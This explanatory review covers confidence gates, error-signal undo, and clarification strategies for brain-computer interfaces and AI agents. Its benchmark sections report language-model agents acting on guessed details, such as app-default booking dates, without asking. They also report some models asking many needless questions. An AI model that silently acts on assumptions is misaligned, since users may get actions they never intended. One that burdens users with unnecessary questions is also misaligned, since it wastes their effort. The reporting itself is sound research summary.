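Many systems use one confidence score both to choose a command and to trigger it. Sultan, Sangani and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroCommitSSM*, trained a neural network to estimate separately which command to choose and whether to trigger it. They recorded EEG, arm-muscle activity and eye movements from 32 adults (average age 25) as they picked up a clock, retrieved a dropped bottle, switched a fan on or off, moved a plant and waved. The participants physically made these movements, 16 times each.

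For every two-second window, the network estimates whether the person is acting or resting, which of the five tasks they are doing, and how ready they are for the robot to start. The readiness score runs from 0 to 1 and counts only if the probability of action is high enough. When it stays above an "on" threshold for several windows in a row, the gate issues a commit, a signal to start. The gate resets when the score falls below a lower "off" threshold.

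The network distinguished action from rest with 95% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on action windows and on rest windows) when tested on people whose data it had not trained on. It misclassified about 52 of every 1,000 rest windows as action, but the gate issued only 0.75 false commits per 1,000. Part of that drop comes from counting, since a burst of misclassified windows can cause at most one commit.

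The rate sounds negligible until one converts it to hours. A new window starts every quarter of a second, so

3,600 seconds ÷ 0.25 = 14,400 windows per hour
14,400 × 0.75 ÷ 1,000 = 10.8 false commits per hour of rest

The rest periods in the study were short, and the researchers reset the gate at the start of each trial, so the figure for someone resting at home could be higher or lower.

The gate also blocked most of the real commands. Only 30% of trials produced any commit at all. Sultan and colleagues put other networks through the same kind of gate, and most of them responded more often but also made more false starts:

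| Decoder | False commits per 1,000 rest windows | Per hour of rest | Trials with a commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroCommitSSM | 0.75 | 11 | 30% |
| Simple linear model, all sensors | 2.37 | 34 | 44% |
| Transformer network, all sensors | 6.49 | 93 | 85% |
| Muscle activity only | 8.66 | 125 | 87% |
| Gaze only | 8.95 | 129 | 40% |
| EEG only | 25.71 | 370 | 80% |

Gaze and muscle activity produced false commits at nearly the same rate, but the muscle decoder responded in more than twice as many trials. NeuroCommitSSM made about 83 fewer false commits per hour of rest than the transformer, but its response rate was 55 percentage points lower. If a false commit is as bad as a missed command, NeuroCommitSSM is better for anyone who gives fewer than about 150 commands for each hour of rest. That probably includes most users of a robot arm, but a person who has to attempt each command three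 times on average might consider a missed command worse than a false commit.

The decoders ended up at different points on the trade-off, so the comparison does not show which network is better at a given level of responsiveness. The gate setting may matter more than the network. When the researchers compared variants of their model, all with one sensor missing, the complete model averaged 7.5 false commits per 1,000 rest windows, compared with about 0.5 under the same conditions in the main results. A looser gate would explain the difference. Removing any one component of the network changed the rate by only about one false commit per 1,000 windows.

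### When sensors fail

Sultan and colleagues also tested NeuroCommitSSM with sensors missing, after training it on a mixture of complete and incomplete recordings:

| Working sensors | Accuracy, action or rest | False commits per 1,000 rest windows | Trials with a commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 95% | 0.75 | 30% |
| Muscle and gaze | 94% | 1.23 | 32% |
| EEG and muscle | 95% | 0.17 | 23% |
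| EEG and gaze | 85% | 0.12 | 14% |
| Muscle only | 94% | 0.89 | 23% |
| EEG only | 79% | 0.29 | 18% |
| Gaze only | 70% | 0.35 | 15% |

NeuroCommitSSM made few false commits in any condition, and an assistive arm should err toward missing a command rather than acting without one. With EEG alone, one of the other networks made about 100 false commits per 1,000 rest windows, or 24 a minute. But NeuroCommitSSM kept its rates low partly by responding less often. Without the muscle sensors, it responded in at most 18% of trials.

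The muscle signal alone was almost as accurate as all three signals together. This is unsurprising because the participants were healthy and moving their arms, but it limits what the study can show about people who cannot move theirs. The EEG and gaze rows are more relevant to someone with little muscle activity, though those results also come from people whose brains were controlling real movements.

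The network also had to identify which task to start. It was right 66% of the time with all sensors and 35% of the time with EEG alone, where guessing would give 20%. Sultan and colleagues argue that these errors do not affect the safety of starting, because the task estimate does not trigger the arm. But starting the wrong task at the right time is still a wrong command, and a readiness score cannot prevent it.

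### Replaying the signals through a robot

Before the arm moves, a supervisor program checks whether the action is possible. It has three states: hold, assist and commit. The arm starts only if the readiness gate is open, a camera has a stable view of the target, and the planning software has found a reachable position and a path without collisions. The supervisor uses the assist state when the user seems ready but the action is not yet feasible. It aborts the movement if conditions change along the way.

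The team tested this on a real robot arm, but with recorded signals, so nobody was controlling the arm live. They replayed 42 trials under each of four versions of the supervisor:

| The arm starts when | False starts | Successes | Average time per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user seems ready | 5 of 42 | 17 of 42 | 41 s |
| The action is feasible | 42 of 42 | 18 of 42 | 45 s |
| Both, without the assist state | 3 of 42 | 31 of 42 | 46 s |
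| Both, with the assist state | 1 of 42 | 41 of 42 | 47 s |

The paper reports average times of 17 to 46 seconds, but these count each failure as zero seconds. The table instead gives those averages divided by the success rate. On that measure, the full set of checks added only about six seconds to a successful trial.

Checking feasibility alone led to a false start every time, because a cup can be within reach whether or not the user wants it. The combined checks did much better, but the 98% success rate is hard to reconcile with a gate that responds in 30% of trials. The two people whose recordings the team replayed may have had unusually clear signals, or the selected trials may have been easier. A live user might also have reacted to the arm by tensing, looking at it or changing their mind. Sultan and colleagues say that replay cannot replace tests with live users, and they plan to work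 with people who have motor impairments.

### A password for inner speech

Another kind of gate stays closed until the user deliberately opens it. Sultan and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Eddy and colleagues in which a muscle "wake gesture" eliminated false activations during everyday movements that the controller was not trained to recognise. A user who can't make a gesture could imagine a keyword phrase instead, as in the inner-speech study by Kunz and colleagues.

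Such a lock is most needed when the BCI is meant to decode inner speech, because the decoder might also pick up thoughts the user wants to keep private. Three participants with severe speech impairments used one in real time, imagining sentences that appeared on a screen. With a vocabulary of 50 words, the decoder got 14% to 33% of words wrong. Two of the participants tried a vocabulary of 125,000 words, and the error rate was between 26% and 54%. The participants preferred imagining speech to attempting it because it took less physical effort.

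To test this, Kunz and colleagues gave one participant tasks likely to prompt inner speech, without telling her to use it. She memorised three arrows, such as up, right, up, and then moved a joystick in those directions. While she was remembering them, a decoder could identify each direction at better than chance from activity in a brain area involved in speech. It could not when she had only one arrow to remember, or when she memorised the same kind of movement as a drawing of lines. The signal grew stronger when the researchers asked her to remember the arrows as words. These comparisons suggest that the decoder was detecting silently rehearsed words rather than a plan to move her hand.

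The decoder could not transcribe free thought. It produced more words when a prompt called for verbal thought, such as recalling a favourite film quote, than when participants tried to clear their minds, but most of the output was gibberish. A gate is still worthwhile, because gibberish becomes a false activation if a speech synthesiser reads it aloud.

The researchers chose the password "Chitty Chitty Bang Bang" because it is long and unusual, according to The New York Times (2025). The accuracy of 98.75% corresponds to 79 correct decisions out of 80, and with so few trials the true error rate could be almost 7%. Only one person tested the system, using imagined sentences with or without the phrase, so the trials do not show how often it would unlock by mistake during a day of ordinary thinking or how reliably it would work for other people.

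A password controls when decoding begins, but the system may still decode anything the user thinks in words after unlocking it. A BCI that decodes attempted speech can be trained to treat inner speech as silence, which protects the user the whole time it is running, though Kunz and colleagues have tested this only on recordings. The difference between attempted and imagined speech was also present in a man who could move only his eyes, so the method might work for people who cannot make any speech movements.

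### Brain signals that follow a mistake

Some wrong actions will get past any gate, and correcting them through the same channel is slow. Suppose a speller decodes a share *a* of selections correctly, and the user deletes wrong letters with an equally error-prone backspace. A correct selection moves the text one step closer to the intended message, and a wrong one adds a letter to delete. The average progress per selection is *a* − (1 − *a*), or 2*a* − 1. Ten letters take about 17 selections at 80% accuracy and 50 at 60%. At 50%, the user makes no progress on average.

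*On Error-Related Potentials During Sensorimotor-Based Brain-Computer Interface* describes the drawbacks of other ways to undo an action. Many users lack the physical ability to operate a second input channel. Reserving one imagined movement for "undo" uses up one of the few that a decoder can distinguish, and adding another makes all of them harder to tell apart.

An error signal avoids these problems because the user produces it without trying. It is the brain activity that occurs when a person sees the machine do something unintended. *Online detection of error-related potentials boosts the performance of mental typewriters* describes how this signal looks in EEG. After a person presses the wrong button, a negative dip appears within about 80 milliseconds, and a larger positive wave follows at 200 to 500 milliseconds. When the person learns of the mistake from feedback, the main dip comes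 after about 250 milliseconds.

Researchers first used the error signal to correct people's own mistakes. In an early experiment by Parra and colleagues, described in the review *Errare machinale est*, seven healthy people responded to images by pressing keys. A decoder recognised errors with 91% accuracy, and reversing the flagged responses lowered the error rate of five participants. The average reduction was 21%, but it varied widely between people. According to *Passive Brain-Computer Interfaces for Enhanced Human-Robot Interaction*, Ferrez and Millán then applied the idea to a BCI, checking for an error signal immediately after each decoded command.

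Implanted electrodes pick up similar signals. Wallace, Benyamini and colleagues (2023), in *Error detection and correction in intracortical brain–machine interfaces controlling two finger groups*, studied an implant that controls finger movements. Hou, Iacobacci and colleagues (2025), in *Error encoding in human speech motor cortex*, found that a speech BCI could detect its own mistakes with up to 86% accuracy from activity in the speech area. This activity also differed between words that sounded wrong and words that had the wrong meaning.

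### Undoing lane changes in a racing game

Weger and colleagues used error signals to correct a brain-computer interface during live play (*Insular error network enables self-correcting intracranial brain-computer interface*, *Nature Communications*, November 2026). They recorded brain activity from ten people with epilepsy who already had electrodes inside the skull for medical monitoring. When the interface did not follow the user's intention, activity arose in the anterior insula, a region deep in the side of the brain, and spread to the prefrontal cortex.

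The participants steered a car between lanes by making grasping movements, which a decoder read from their brain activity. *When a brain interface should undo a command*, from the newsletter BCI, Decoded (2026), reports that recordings from the anterior insula separated unwanted from intended lane changes with up to 93% accuracy. For live correction, the team trained a classifier for each person on the first second after a lane change and set it to avoid false alarms. It caught about 75% of wrong lane changes and flagged 5% of correct ones.

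Two participants played with the correction on, which returned the car to its previous lane when an error was detected. Their combined results improved, though not equally for both. The game suited the method because players had three to four seconds to react to an obstacle, so a one-second delay still left time to recover. The classifier could not help with missed commands, which the team had left out because they could not tell exactly when those occurred. The experiment shows that live undoing can work, but it tested only two people, both able to move their hands, so it does not show how much the method would help someone with paralysis.

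### When automatic undo helps

An undo system corrects some wrong actions and spoils some right ones. Let *e* be the share of actions that are wrong to begin with, *t* the share of wrong actions that the system catches, and *f* the share of correct actions that it flags by mistake. If there are only two possible actions, reversing one always produces the other, and the error rate after automatic undo is

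*e*(1 − *t*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The first term counts the errors it misses, and the second the correct actions it reverses. Undo helps if this total is smaller than *e*. That requires (1 − *e*)*f* to be smaller than *et*, which rearranges to

*e* > *f* ÷ (*t* + *f*)

With *t* = 0.75 and *f* = 0.05, the boundary is 0.05 ÷ 0.80, or 6.25%. BCI, Decoded works through two cases with these rates. If an interface makes 1,000 errors in 10,000 actions, undo leaves 250 of them uncorrected and wrongly reverses 450 of the 9,000 correct actions, so the error rate falls from 10% to 7%. If the interface makes only 100 errors, undo leaves 25 uncorrected and wrongly reverses 495 of the 9,900 correct actions, so the error rate rises from 1% to 5.2%.

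A system that classifies right and wrong actions equally well has *t* + *f* = 1, so its boundary is *f*. If the speech decoder that Hou and colleagues tested were 86% accurate on both, automatic undo would help only when more than 14% of its words were wrong. Automatic undo can therefore stop helping as an interface improves and makes fewer errors.

The same boundary applies to the speller, where undoing a letter means deleting it so that the user can try again. Progress per selection becomes *a*(1 − *f*) − (1 − *a*)(1 − *t*), which gives the following averages for ten letters:

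| Selections decoded correctly | Backspace only | With automatic undo |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50 | 21 |
| 80% | 17 | 14 |
| 99% | 10.2 | 10.7 |

The gain is large for a poor decoder, while a good one loses a little speed.

The boundary also depends on how much harm each of the two mistakes does. In the first cup example, undoing an unwanted fetch gains 0.8 and undoing a wanted one loses 0.6, provided the assistant can restore the original situation. The boundary then falls from 6.25% to 4.8%.

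An assistant with a calibrated goal probability doesn't have to apply one policy to every action. When the system flags an action, the probability that it was really wrong is

*et* ÷ (*et* + (1 − *e*)*f*)

The probability that a flagged action was wrong is 62.5% if 10% of all actions are wrong, 50% if 6.25% are, and only 13% if 1% are. The assistant can replace this overall error rate, *e*, with 1 − p for each action, where p is its estimate, before acting, of the probability that the action is right. It would then undo a flagged action only if p was below 93.75%.

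Suppose an interface makes ten errors in 1,000 actions, eight of them among 100 actions it was unsure about. Undoing every action the error signal flags would raise the total to 52 errors. Undoing flagged actions only among the doubtful 100 would lower the total from ten to about 8.6. The improvement is small, but it makes the error signal useful even though the interface is 99% accurate.

### Slowing down instead of undoing

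When control is continuous, a system can slow a movement, which is a milder correction than undoing it. In *Closed-loop error damping in human BCI using pre-error motor cortex activity*, Gontier, Hockeimer and colleagues (2026) reduced a cursor's speed to 30% whenever a classifier detected that it was moving away from its target. They describe earlier experiments in monkeys in which an error signal gave the animal more time to finish or stopped a finger movement. A slowed cursor keeps moving, so the user can see where it is going and correct it.

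Three people with spinal cord injuries tested this live with implanted electrodes. All three found the task easier with the correction. The participant with the weakest control, who had reached only 37% of targets in earlier sessions, reached more targets, but his cursor did not take a straighter path. A second participant improved on every measure. The third already reached almost all the targets and gained little on the basic task, but he finished faster when he had to hold a virtual cup steady under an ice dispenser.

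The break-even rule helps to explain this pattern. If a cursor moves either straight towards the target or straight away from it, slowing it on a flag increases average progress by 0.7 × (*et* − (1 − *e*)*f*). The break-even point is therefore the same as before, but both the gains and the losses are smaller than with stopping or reversing. Error rates in continuous control are often far above the break-even point. In most of the recordings that Gontier and colleagues selected to develop the classifier, the cursor was moving away from its target at least 30% of the time.

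Timing matters more here than in the racing game. The motor cortex signals began to change up to 80 milliseconds before the cursor went off course, perhaps because users could see the error coming. Including this period in training shortened the detection delay without a significant loss of accuracy. Gontier and colleagues think the insula classifier is probably unsuitable for continuous control because it relies on long windows recorded well after the error began.

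### Wrong goal or wrong method

Most of these systems detect only that something went wrong, which is enough to reverse a lane change but not to repair a more complex action. If a robot arm brings the right cup at an awkward angle, taking the cup away would make things worse.

In October 2026, Uko reported in *Mind-reading tech aims to make AI actually intelligent* on a system that detects from brain activity when a user feels misunderstood. The research behind it appears to be *Neural Value Alignment: Human–AI Collaboration Under Goal–Action Ambiguity*, which Xu and colleagues at the South Korean university KAIST and Microsoft Research Asia published in *IEEE Transactions on Cybernetics* in August. They recorded EEG while people watched an AI perform tasks. The signals differed depending on whether the AI had the wrong goal or was pursuing the right goal in an unexpected way.

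In the team's design, a wrong-goal signal makes the AI search again for what the person wants, while a wrong-method signal makes it keep the goal and change its approach. An arm with such a decoder could go back for the glass in the first case and adjust its grip in the second. In simulations, the AI adapted faster with both signals than with either one alone, including when the person's goal suddenly changed or some feedback was missing. The brain responses came from real people but the adaptation was simulated, so the study does not show that a person working with the AI would get better help.

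A user may be surprised when the arm takes a longer route around a vase but still prefer that route. If the AI treats every surprise as a correction, it may learn to avoid good solutions that the user didn't expect.

### Actions that cannot be undone

An error signal comes too late if the action has already done its harm. A car can return to its lane, but an assistant cannot take back a spoken sentence or spilled tea. BCI, Decoded argues that the deadline for a correction depends on the action and falls at the last moment when reversing it is still useful. The system has to record the signal, analyse it and complete the reversal before then.

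Designers can sometimes move the deadline for cancelling an action. An email program can hold a message for three seconds before sending it, which leaves time to detect an error signal and cancel. A robot arm can reach for a cup at once, since it can easily draw back, and apply a stricter threshold before it tilts the cup towards the user's mouth. The BCI that shows each word on a screen before speaking the sentence also leaves time to catch an error.

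An assistant could also show what it is about to do, for instance by highlighting the cup on a screen, and go ahead unless it detects an error signal. This amounts to asking a question that the user answers without effort. Take the hot tea example, in which fetching the cup by mistake is worth −1. Suppose the preview costs 0.02 in time, and the error signal is as reliable as in the racing game. Then

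EU(preview) = 0.97p + 0.35(1 − p) − 0.02 = 0.33 + 0.62p

When p is between 0.88 and 0.96, this is higher than the value of acting immediately or asking an ordinary question, even if the assistant reads every answer correctly. Below that range, the benefit of asking outweighs its extra burden.

The calculation assumes that people react to a highlighted cup as strongly as to a mistake that has already happened. The players in the racing game saw their car change lanes, but a proposal might produce a weaker signal. The preview would also miss a quarter of the unwanted actions, so at a goal probability of 90%, the arm would still fetch hot tea that nobody wanted once in every 40 attempts.

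## Experiments on assistants that ask questions or offer help

A preview lets the user object without effort, but an ordinary question takes time to answer. A useful question distinguishes between the user's most likely goals, is easy to answer, and has an answer that would change what the assistant does. If the arm would bring a tray holding both the cup and the glass anyway, the assistant doesn't need to ask which one the user wants.

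*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) applies this reasoning to language-model agents, programs in which a language model operates other software to carry out tasks. The agent asks a question only when it expects the answer to both reduce its uncertainty about the user's goal and improve what it does next.

### A yes-or-no question or a menu

Suppose there is a 40% chance that the user wants the cup, 30% the glass, 20% a blanket and 10% an open window. The right action is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. Answering a yes-or-no question costs the user 0.05 and choosing from a menu of four costs 0.15. If the assistant always reads the answer correctly, the options compare as follows:

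| Option | Chance of the right action | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the cup without asking | 40% | 0.40 |
| Ask "Something to drink?" | 60% | 0.55 |
| Ask "The cup?" | 70% | 0.65 |
| Show a menu of all four | 100% | 0.85 |

If the user answers no to "The cup?", the assistant brings the glass, which is right half the time. "Something to drink?" is a worse question because a yes doesn't distinguish between the two most likely goals. "The cup or the window?" would give the most information a yes-or-no answer can, because it divides the probability exactly in half, but it would be no more useful than "The cup?", since the assistant would still do the right thing 70% of the time.

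The menu is the best choice here because the user's wishes are uncertain. If the probabilities were 90%, 6%, 2% and 2%, asking "The cup?" would be worth 0.91, fetching it without asking 0.90, and showing the menu 0.85. The best choice also depends on how often the assistant misreads answers. In the original example, if it read 90% of yes-or-no answers correctly, the menu would be better only if it read at least 73% of menu choices correctly.

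### KnowNo and conformal prediction

These calculations need utilities, which designers rarely know. *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) introduced KnowNo, a robot system that instead decides when to ask by aiming for a chosen success rate. A language model scores several possible actions for each instruction, and the robot discards the unlikely ones. It carries out the remaining action if there is only one and asks a person for help if there are several.

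The cut-off comes from a statistical method called conformal prediction. The designer collects held-out cases, which are examples that played no part in training and for which the right action is known. Each case gets a score of one minus the probability that the model gave to the right action, so a high score means the model did badly. For *n* cases and an accepted failure rate *ε*, the designer sorts the scores from low to high and takes the one at position

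(*n* + 1) × (1 − *ε*), rounded up

With 99 cases and a 10% failure rate, the threshold is the 90th-lowest score. If that score is 0.85, the robot keeps every action with a probability of at least 15%. If fetching the cup has a probability of 70% and fetching the glass 20%, the robot keeps both actions and asks the user. If the probabilities are 88% and 8%, it keeps only the first and fetches the cup.

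The method guarantees that

P(the right action is among those kept) ≥ 1 − *ε*

If the person always picks correctly when asked, the robot is guaranteed to do the right thing at least 90% of the time, even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated. An overconfident model gives some right actions very low probabilities, which lowers the cut-off for keeping an option, so the robot keeps more options and asks more often.

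However, the 90% is an average over all instructions, including those on which the robot asked. Suppose the robot acts alone on 20 of 100 instructions and asks about the other 80. It may discard the right action ten times, and all ten could be among those 20, so half of its unsupervised actions would be wrong. The method also treats every mistake as equally bad, whether the cup is empty or holds hot tea. If the robot misreads the user's answers, its success rate can fall below 90%.

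The held-out cases may also be unrepresentative by chance. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a stricter version that limits this risk separately. To be 95% sure of a 90% rate with 99 cases, a designer would have to use the 95th score instead of the 90th, which would make the robot ask more often.

Most importantly, the guarantee assumes that the held-out cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning their order makes no statistical difference. Brain signals break this assumption when they drift. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) shows that when conditions change, the success rate falls by at most the total variation distance between the old and new conditions, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. If that distance is 0.05, a guaranteed success rate of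 90% could drop to 85%. The paper also describes a running test that compares each new case with earlier ones and raises an alert when they no longer look alike.

The robot's own behaviour can change the conditions too. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) studies robots that move among other agents. When a robot becomes more cautious, the other agents react, and the data behind its predictions no longer apply. The paper proposes recalibrating repeatedly as the robot's behaviour changes, and gives conditions under which this process converges. The same could happen with a BCI, because a user who learns that the assistant will ask before acting may signal less carefully. These papers deal with movement, though, so their methods would need testing on people's commands.

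### Whether agents notice that something is missing

An assistant can use conformal prediction to detect when its list of options is too long, but not to find missing details in an instruction if nobody has listed them. Most research on finding such details has used language-model agents that receive clear text.

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, used 500 real reports of software faults. GPT-4o, a language model, shortened each report by removing details such as code and error messages. Six models then received either the full or the shortened version and could put questions to a simulated user, also played by GPT-4o, who had the full report. The researchers told the models either that they could ask if anything was unclear ("neutral" below) or that asking was critical to success ("strong"):

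| Model | Failed to ask when needed: neutral | Asked needlessly: neutral | Failed to ask when needed: strong | Asked needlessly: strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

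With the stronger wording, only Claude Sonnet 4 improved on both counts. Llama asked about almost everything, DeepSeek asked less than before, and Qwen never asked. Designers therefore can't assume that an instruction such as "ask if unsure" will affect different models in the same way.

Every model fixed more faults when it had to ask questions than when it had only the shortened report. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with full reports, and Llama reached 54%. The Claude Sonnet models looked through the code first and asked only about what they could not find there. DeepSeek often asked about technical details that the person reporting the fault would not know. *Asking What Matters* (2026) addresses the same problem by measuring which missing details affect success most and which questions users can answer.

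These models are now old, but newer ones also differ widely in how often they ask. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* tested three models on incomplete office tasks, with 100 sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked, their first question came on average about halfway through the task. By then, the agent may have done a lot of work based on a wrong assumption.

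### What recent agents ask about

In *iPrefBench*, Ning, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested seven more recent models on 130 phone tasks. Each agent received a record of 3,051 past activities of one fictional user. Some details missing from a request, such as the user's usual restaurant, were in that record. Only a simulated user knew the others, such as tonight's party size. An ideal agent would look up the first kind and ask about the second.

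| Model | Tasks completed correctly | Needed details it asked for | Requests that were needless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 48% | 44% | 34% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39% | 26% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36% | 24% | 23% |
| Kimi K3 | 36% | 16% | 25% |
| Qwen 3.8-Flash-Next | 32% | 26% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 30% | 11% | 29% |
| Qwen 3.8-27B | 26% | 21% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, told to clarify first | 54% | 85% | 58% |
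| Qwen 3.8-27B, told to clarify first | 35% | 69% | 39% |

The agents could operate the phone well. Claude Opus 5 carried out 92% of the required operations, but often with the wrong details. Sometimes an agent considered asking the user but guessed instead. Other times it didn't notice there was a choice, as when one agent booked a trip on the dates the app had filled in. With the full activity record instead of none, Qwen 3.8-27B asked fewer needless questions, but also fewer needed ones.

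The last two rows show the effect of a separate step in which the agent looks for gaps and asks about them before starting. For Claude Sonnet 5, the published rates imply that this step adds about ten requests for each additional task completed correctly, and that six of the ten are needless. That may be acceptable to someone who can type or speak. Users of one brain-controlled robot arm needed six seconds per command. At that rate, ten replies would take at least a minute, and far longer if the user had to spell them out.

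In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied which kinds of gaps in instructions lead agents to ask questions. They took 48 computer tasks and made each one's goal, context or constraints either ambiguous or missing. Five models attempted every version with each of four harnesses, the software that supplies a model with context and tools, for 20,160 runs in total. Agents finished the task and obeyed all its constraints in 76.5% of runs with complete instructions, but in 12.5% of runs with the goal missing. When the constraints were missing, agents finished as many tasks as they did with complete instructions, but none of the finished runs obeyed the constraints.

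The score of zero is partly due to the design, since nobody had told the agents about those restrictions. The more useful result is that the agents rarely checked. Nobody answered their questions in this experiment, so Huang and colleagues estimated the effect of answers by assuming that a run in which the agent asked would have gone as well as one with complete instructions. On that assumption, success would rise by 24 percentage points where the goal was missing but by only three where the constraints were missing.

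Agents seem to ask questions when they are stuck, but not when they could continue and perhaps shouldn't. This fits the phone tests, where agents asked 2.3 times as many questions when the user's preferred option was unavailable. A robot arm with the same habit would ask for help if it could not find the cup, but would not ask whether the user wanted hot tea near their face.

The harness also affected how often agents asked questions. They asked in 26.6% of incomplete tasks with one harness and in 8.5% to 10.7% with the other three. A test of a model on its own may therefore be a poor predictor of how often a finished product will ask.

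### When asking does not help

*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives a less favourable picture of asking. A language model played 44 different people and put standard web tasks in each person's own words. Nine agents, including ones based on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met 69% of the requirements with the original instructions and 44% with the rewritten ones. They asked 609 questions in 3,330 runs, and only 24% of the questions concerned something the user had left out.

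The researchers then forced GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting. Its score on the rewritten requests did not improve (43.4% before, 42.1% after). On tasks such as booking or ordering, its score with the original instructions fell from 58.3% to 47.2%, because the simulated user's replies added conditions that were not in the original task. The score may therefore understate how well the agent served that user.

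The two benchmarks probably gave different results because they contain different problems. Ning and colleagues built most of their phone tasks around a detail that only the user knew and that an agent was unlikely to guess. In the web tasks, requirements the user had not mentioned were alone responsible for just 17% of the cases in which an agent lost points. In 60%, the agent tried to do what the user said and got it wrong, which asking a question first is unlikely to prevent. Forcing an assistant to ask is therefore useful only where missing information is a common cause of failure.

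An assistant can also choose an option between asking and silently guessing. *AgentHabit* (2026) classifies how agents handle missing information, and its categories include starting work while asking and proceeding on a stated assumption. For someone who communicates slowly, "I'll book for two people at seven" may be better than two questions, because the user has to respond only if a detail is wrong. Stating an assumption this way is a poor choice if the booking can't be cancelled or if the assistant often misses objections.

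### From clear text to noisy signals

Agents probably also fail to notice missing details when the input channel is noisy, because the failure happens after the words reach the agent. An agent that accepts an app's default dates when someone types "book a flight" will probably do the same when someone spells it with a BCI. It may do so more often, since people who spell slowly have good reason to leave details out.

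The benefit of asking is less certain to carry over. Ning and colleagues found that 96.6% of their simulated user's answers were accurate and to the point, and a decoder will rarely match that. Real people may also be less forthcoming than simulated ones. Li and colleagues cite a comparison with 451 people in which simulated users were wordier and gave more complete information at the start.

These benchmarks test instructions in which something is missing or ambiguous, but a decoder often produces an instruction that is clear and wrong, such as "call Tom" instead of "call Tam". Each test also begins with a real request, so none measures whether an agent would recognise that the user wanted nothing. Researchers could test for both problems by adding a decoder's typical errors to the user's instructions and replies, and by including text decoded while the user was resting.

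How often an agent asks is also a poor measure of its judgement, because an agent that always asks will never miss a vague instruction. *CLEAT* (2026), a method for training agents to ask, therefore reports both how often its agent asked when instructions were vague (86%) and how often it was right about whether to ask across all instructions, vague and clear (84%).

### Offering help without being asked

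Some assistants infer from a person's behaviour that they need help, and offer it without being asked. Most behaviour is not a sign that someone wants help, so even an assistant that is good at detecting this will make many unwanted offers. Suppose a user wants help at 2% of the moments an assistant checks, and the assistant offers it at 90% of those moments but also at 5% of the others. In 1,000 checks, it makes 18 wanted offers and 49 unwanted ones, so almost three-quarters of its offers are unwanted.

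Whether an unwanted offer is tolerable depends on how much trouble it causes the user. Mutlu gives the example of Gmail's Smart Compose, which suggests an ending for a sentence in grey. The user can ignore it by continuing to type, so the program can make suggestions even when it is unsure. Google Maps varies how it helps: it changes the route by itself if a road is closed, asks before taking a faster route, and, when it has less reason to interrupt, only displays the traffic. These examples illustrate design choices and don't show how many offers people wanted.

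Offers may be harder to ignore on a noisy channel. With gaze control, users may select a suggestion just by reading it, which is known as the Midas touch problem. In a P300 speller, an offer that appears mid-word may distract the user and weaken the signal for the letter they want. An assistant could wait to make offers until the user finishes a word or pauses, though a pause may mean that they are concentrating.

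The designer also has to decide how the assistant should interpret silence. Horvitz's LookOut program treated it as a no and withdrew its offer. According to Mutlu, the Apple Watch asks a wearer who has fallen whether they are all right, and calls the emergency services if they don't reply within 60 seconds. This makes sense because a badly hurt person may be unable to answer. A paralysed user's silence is harder to interpret, because they may have answered without the decoder detecting it. The safer default depends on which mistake would do more harm, so it can differ between a fall alarm and an offer to fetch a drink.

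### Choosing whole phrases by brain signal

For people who spell with a BCI, suggested words and phrases are a common form of unrequested help. In *ChatBCI*, Hong, Wang and Najafizadeh (2024) of Rutgers University added suggestions from a language model to a P300 speller so that users would not have to spell every word. *MindChat* (2025) did something similar with GPT-4o. *Near-optimal P300 speller performance using large language models* ran simulations with EEG from 78 people and found that language models could raise typing speed by up to about 45% when the decoder was trained on the same person's data, and by up to about 75% when it was trained on other people's.

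In November 2026, Rutgers engineers reported on a successor, ChatBCI-Assist, in *IEEE Transactions on Biomedical Engineering*. They adapted its language model to messages that people with ALS are likely to need. The model uses the conversation and the user's earlier choices to suggest words and whole phrases, shown on the screen beside the letters. Users select an item as in other P300 spellers, and the flashing stops once the system has enough evidence of their choice. 张 (2026) explains in *无需逐字拼写* that the system recognises a deliberate choice among the items on the screen and cannot read other thoughts. Users can ignore the suggestions and spell instead. The model runs on a local computer, which keeps private messages off the internet.

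*Pisanie myślami przyspieszyło bez operacji. Naukowcy pokazali potencjał AI* (Łysoń, 2026) describes a test of an AI system that lets people type by thought without surgery. Ten healthy people averaged 19.7 characters a minute when they had to copy sentences exactly, almost twice as fast as with suggestions from a dictionary. When they only had to convey the meaning, they averaged 30.7 characters a minute, almost three times as fast as with the dictionary. They also found the system less tiring.

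As Łysoń points out, the system needed fewer selections because the language model wrote more of the text, not because it read brain signals three times as fast. Characters per minute can exaggerate this benefit, because one selection counts for more if the suggested phrase is longer. "Please pour me a glass of water" has 31 characters and "I want water" has 12, but the longer phrase conveys little more. Selections or seconds per message would be a fairer measure. Even so, a system that conveys the request sooner is a real improvement for a person who wants a drink.

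The larger concern is that suggestions may steer people towards messages that are easy to send but not quite what they mean. Suppose each selection takes six seconds and the user wants to write "My left arm hurts". Spelling it takes 17 selections, or 102 seconds. If the screen offers "I am in pain", the user can send that in six seconds. The message is true and the user chose it, so this is not intent drift. But the carer doesn't learn where the pain is, and the user needs more selections to tell them.

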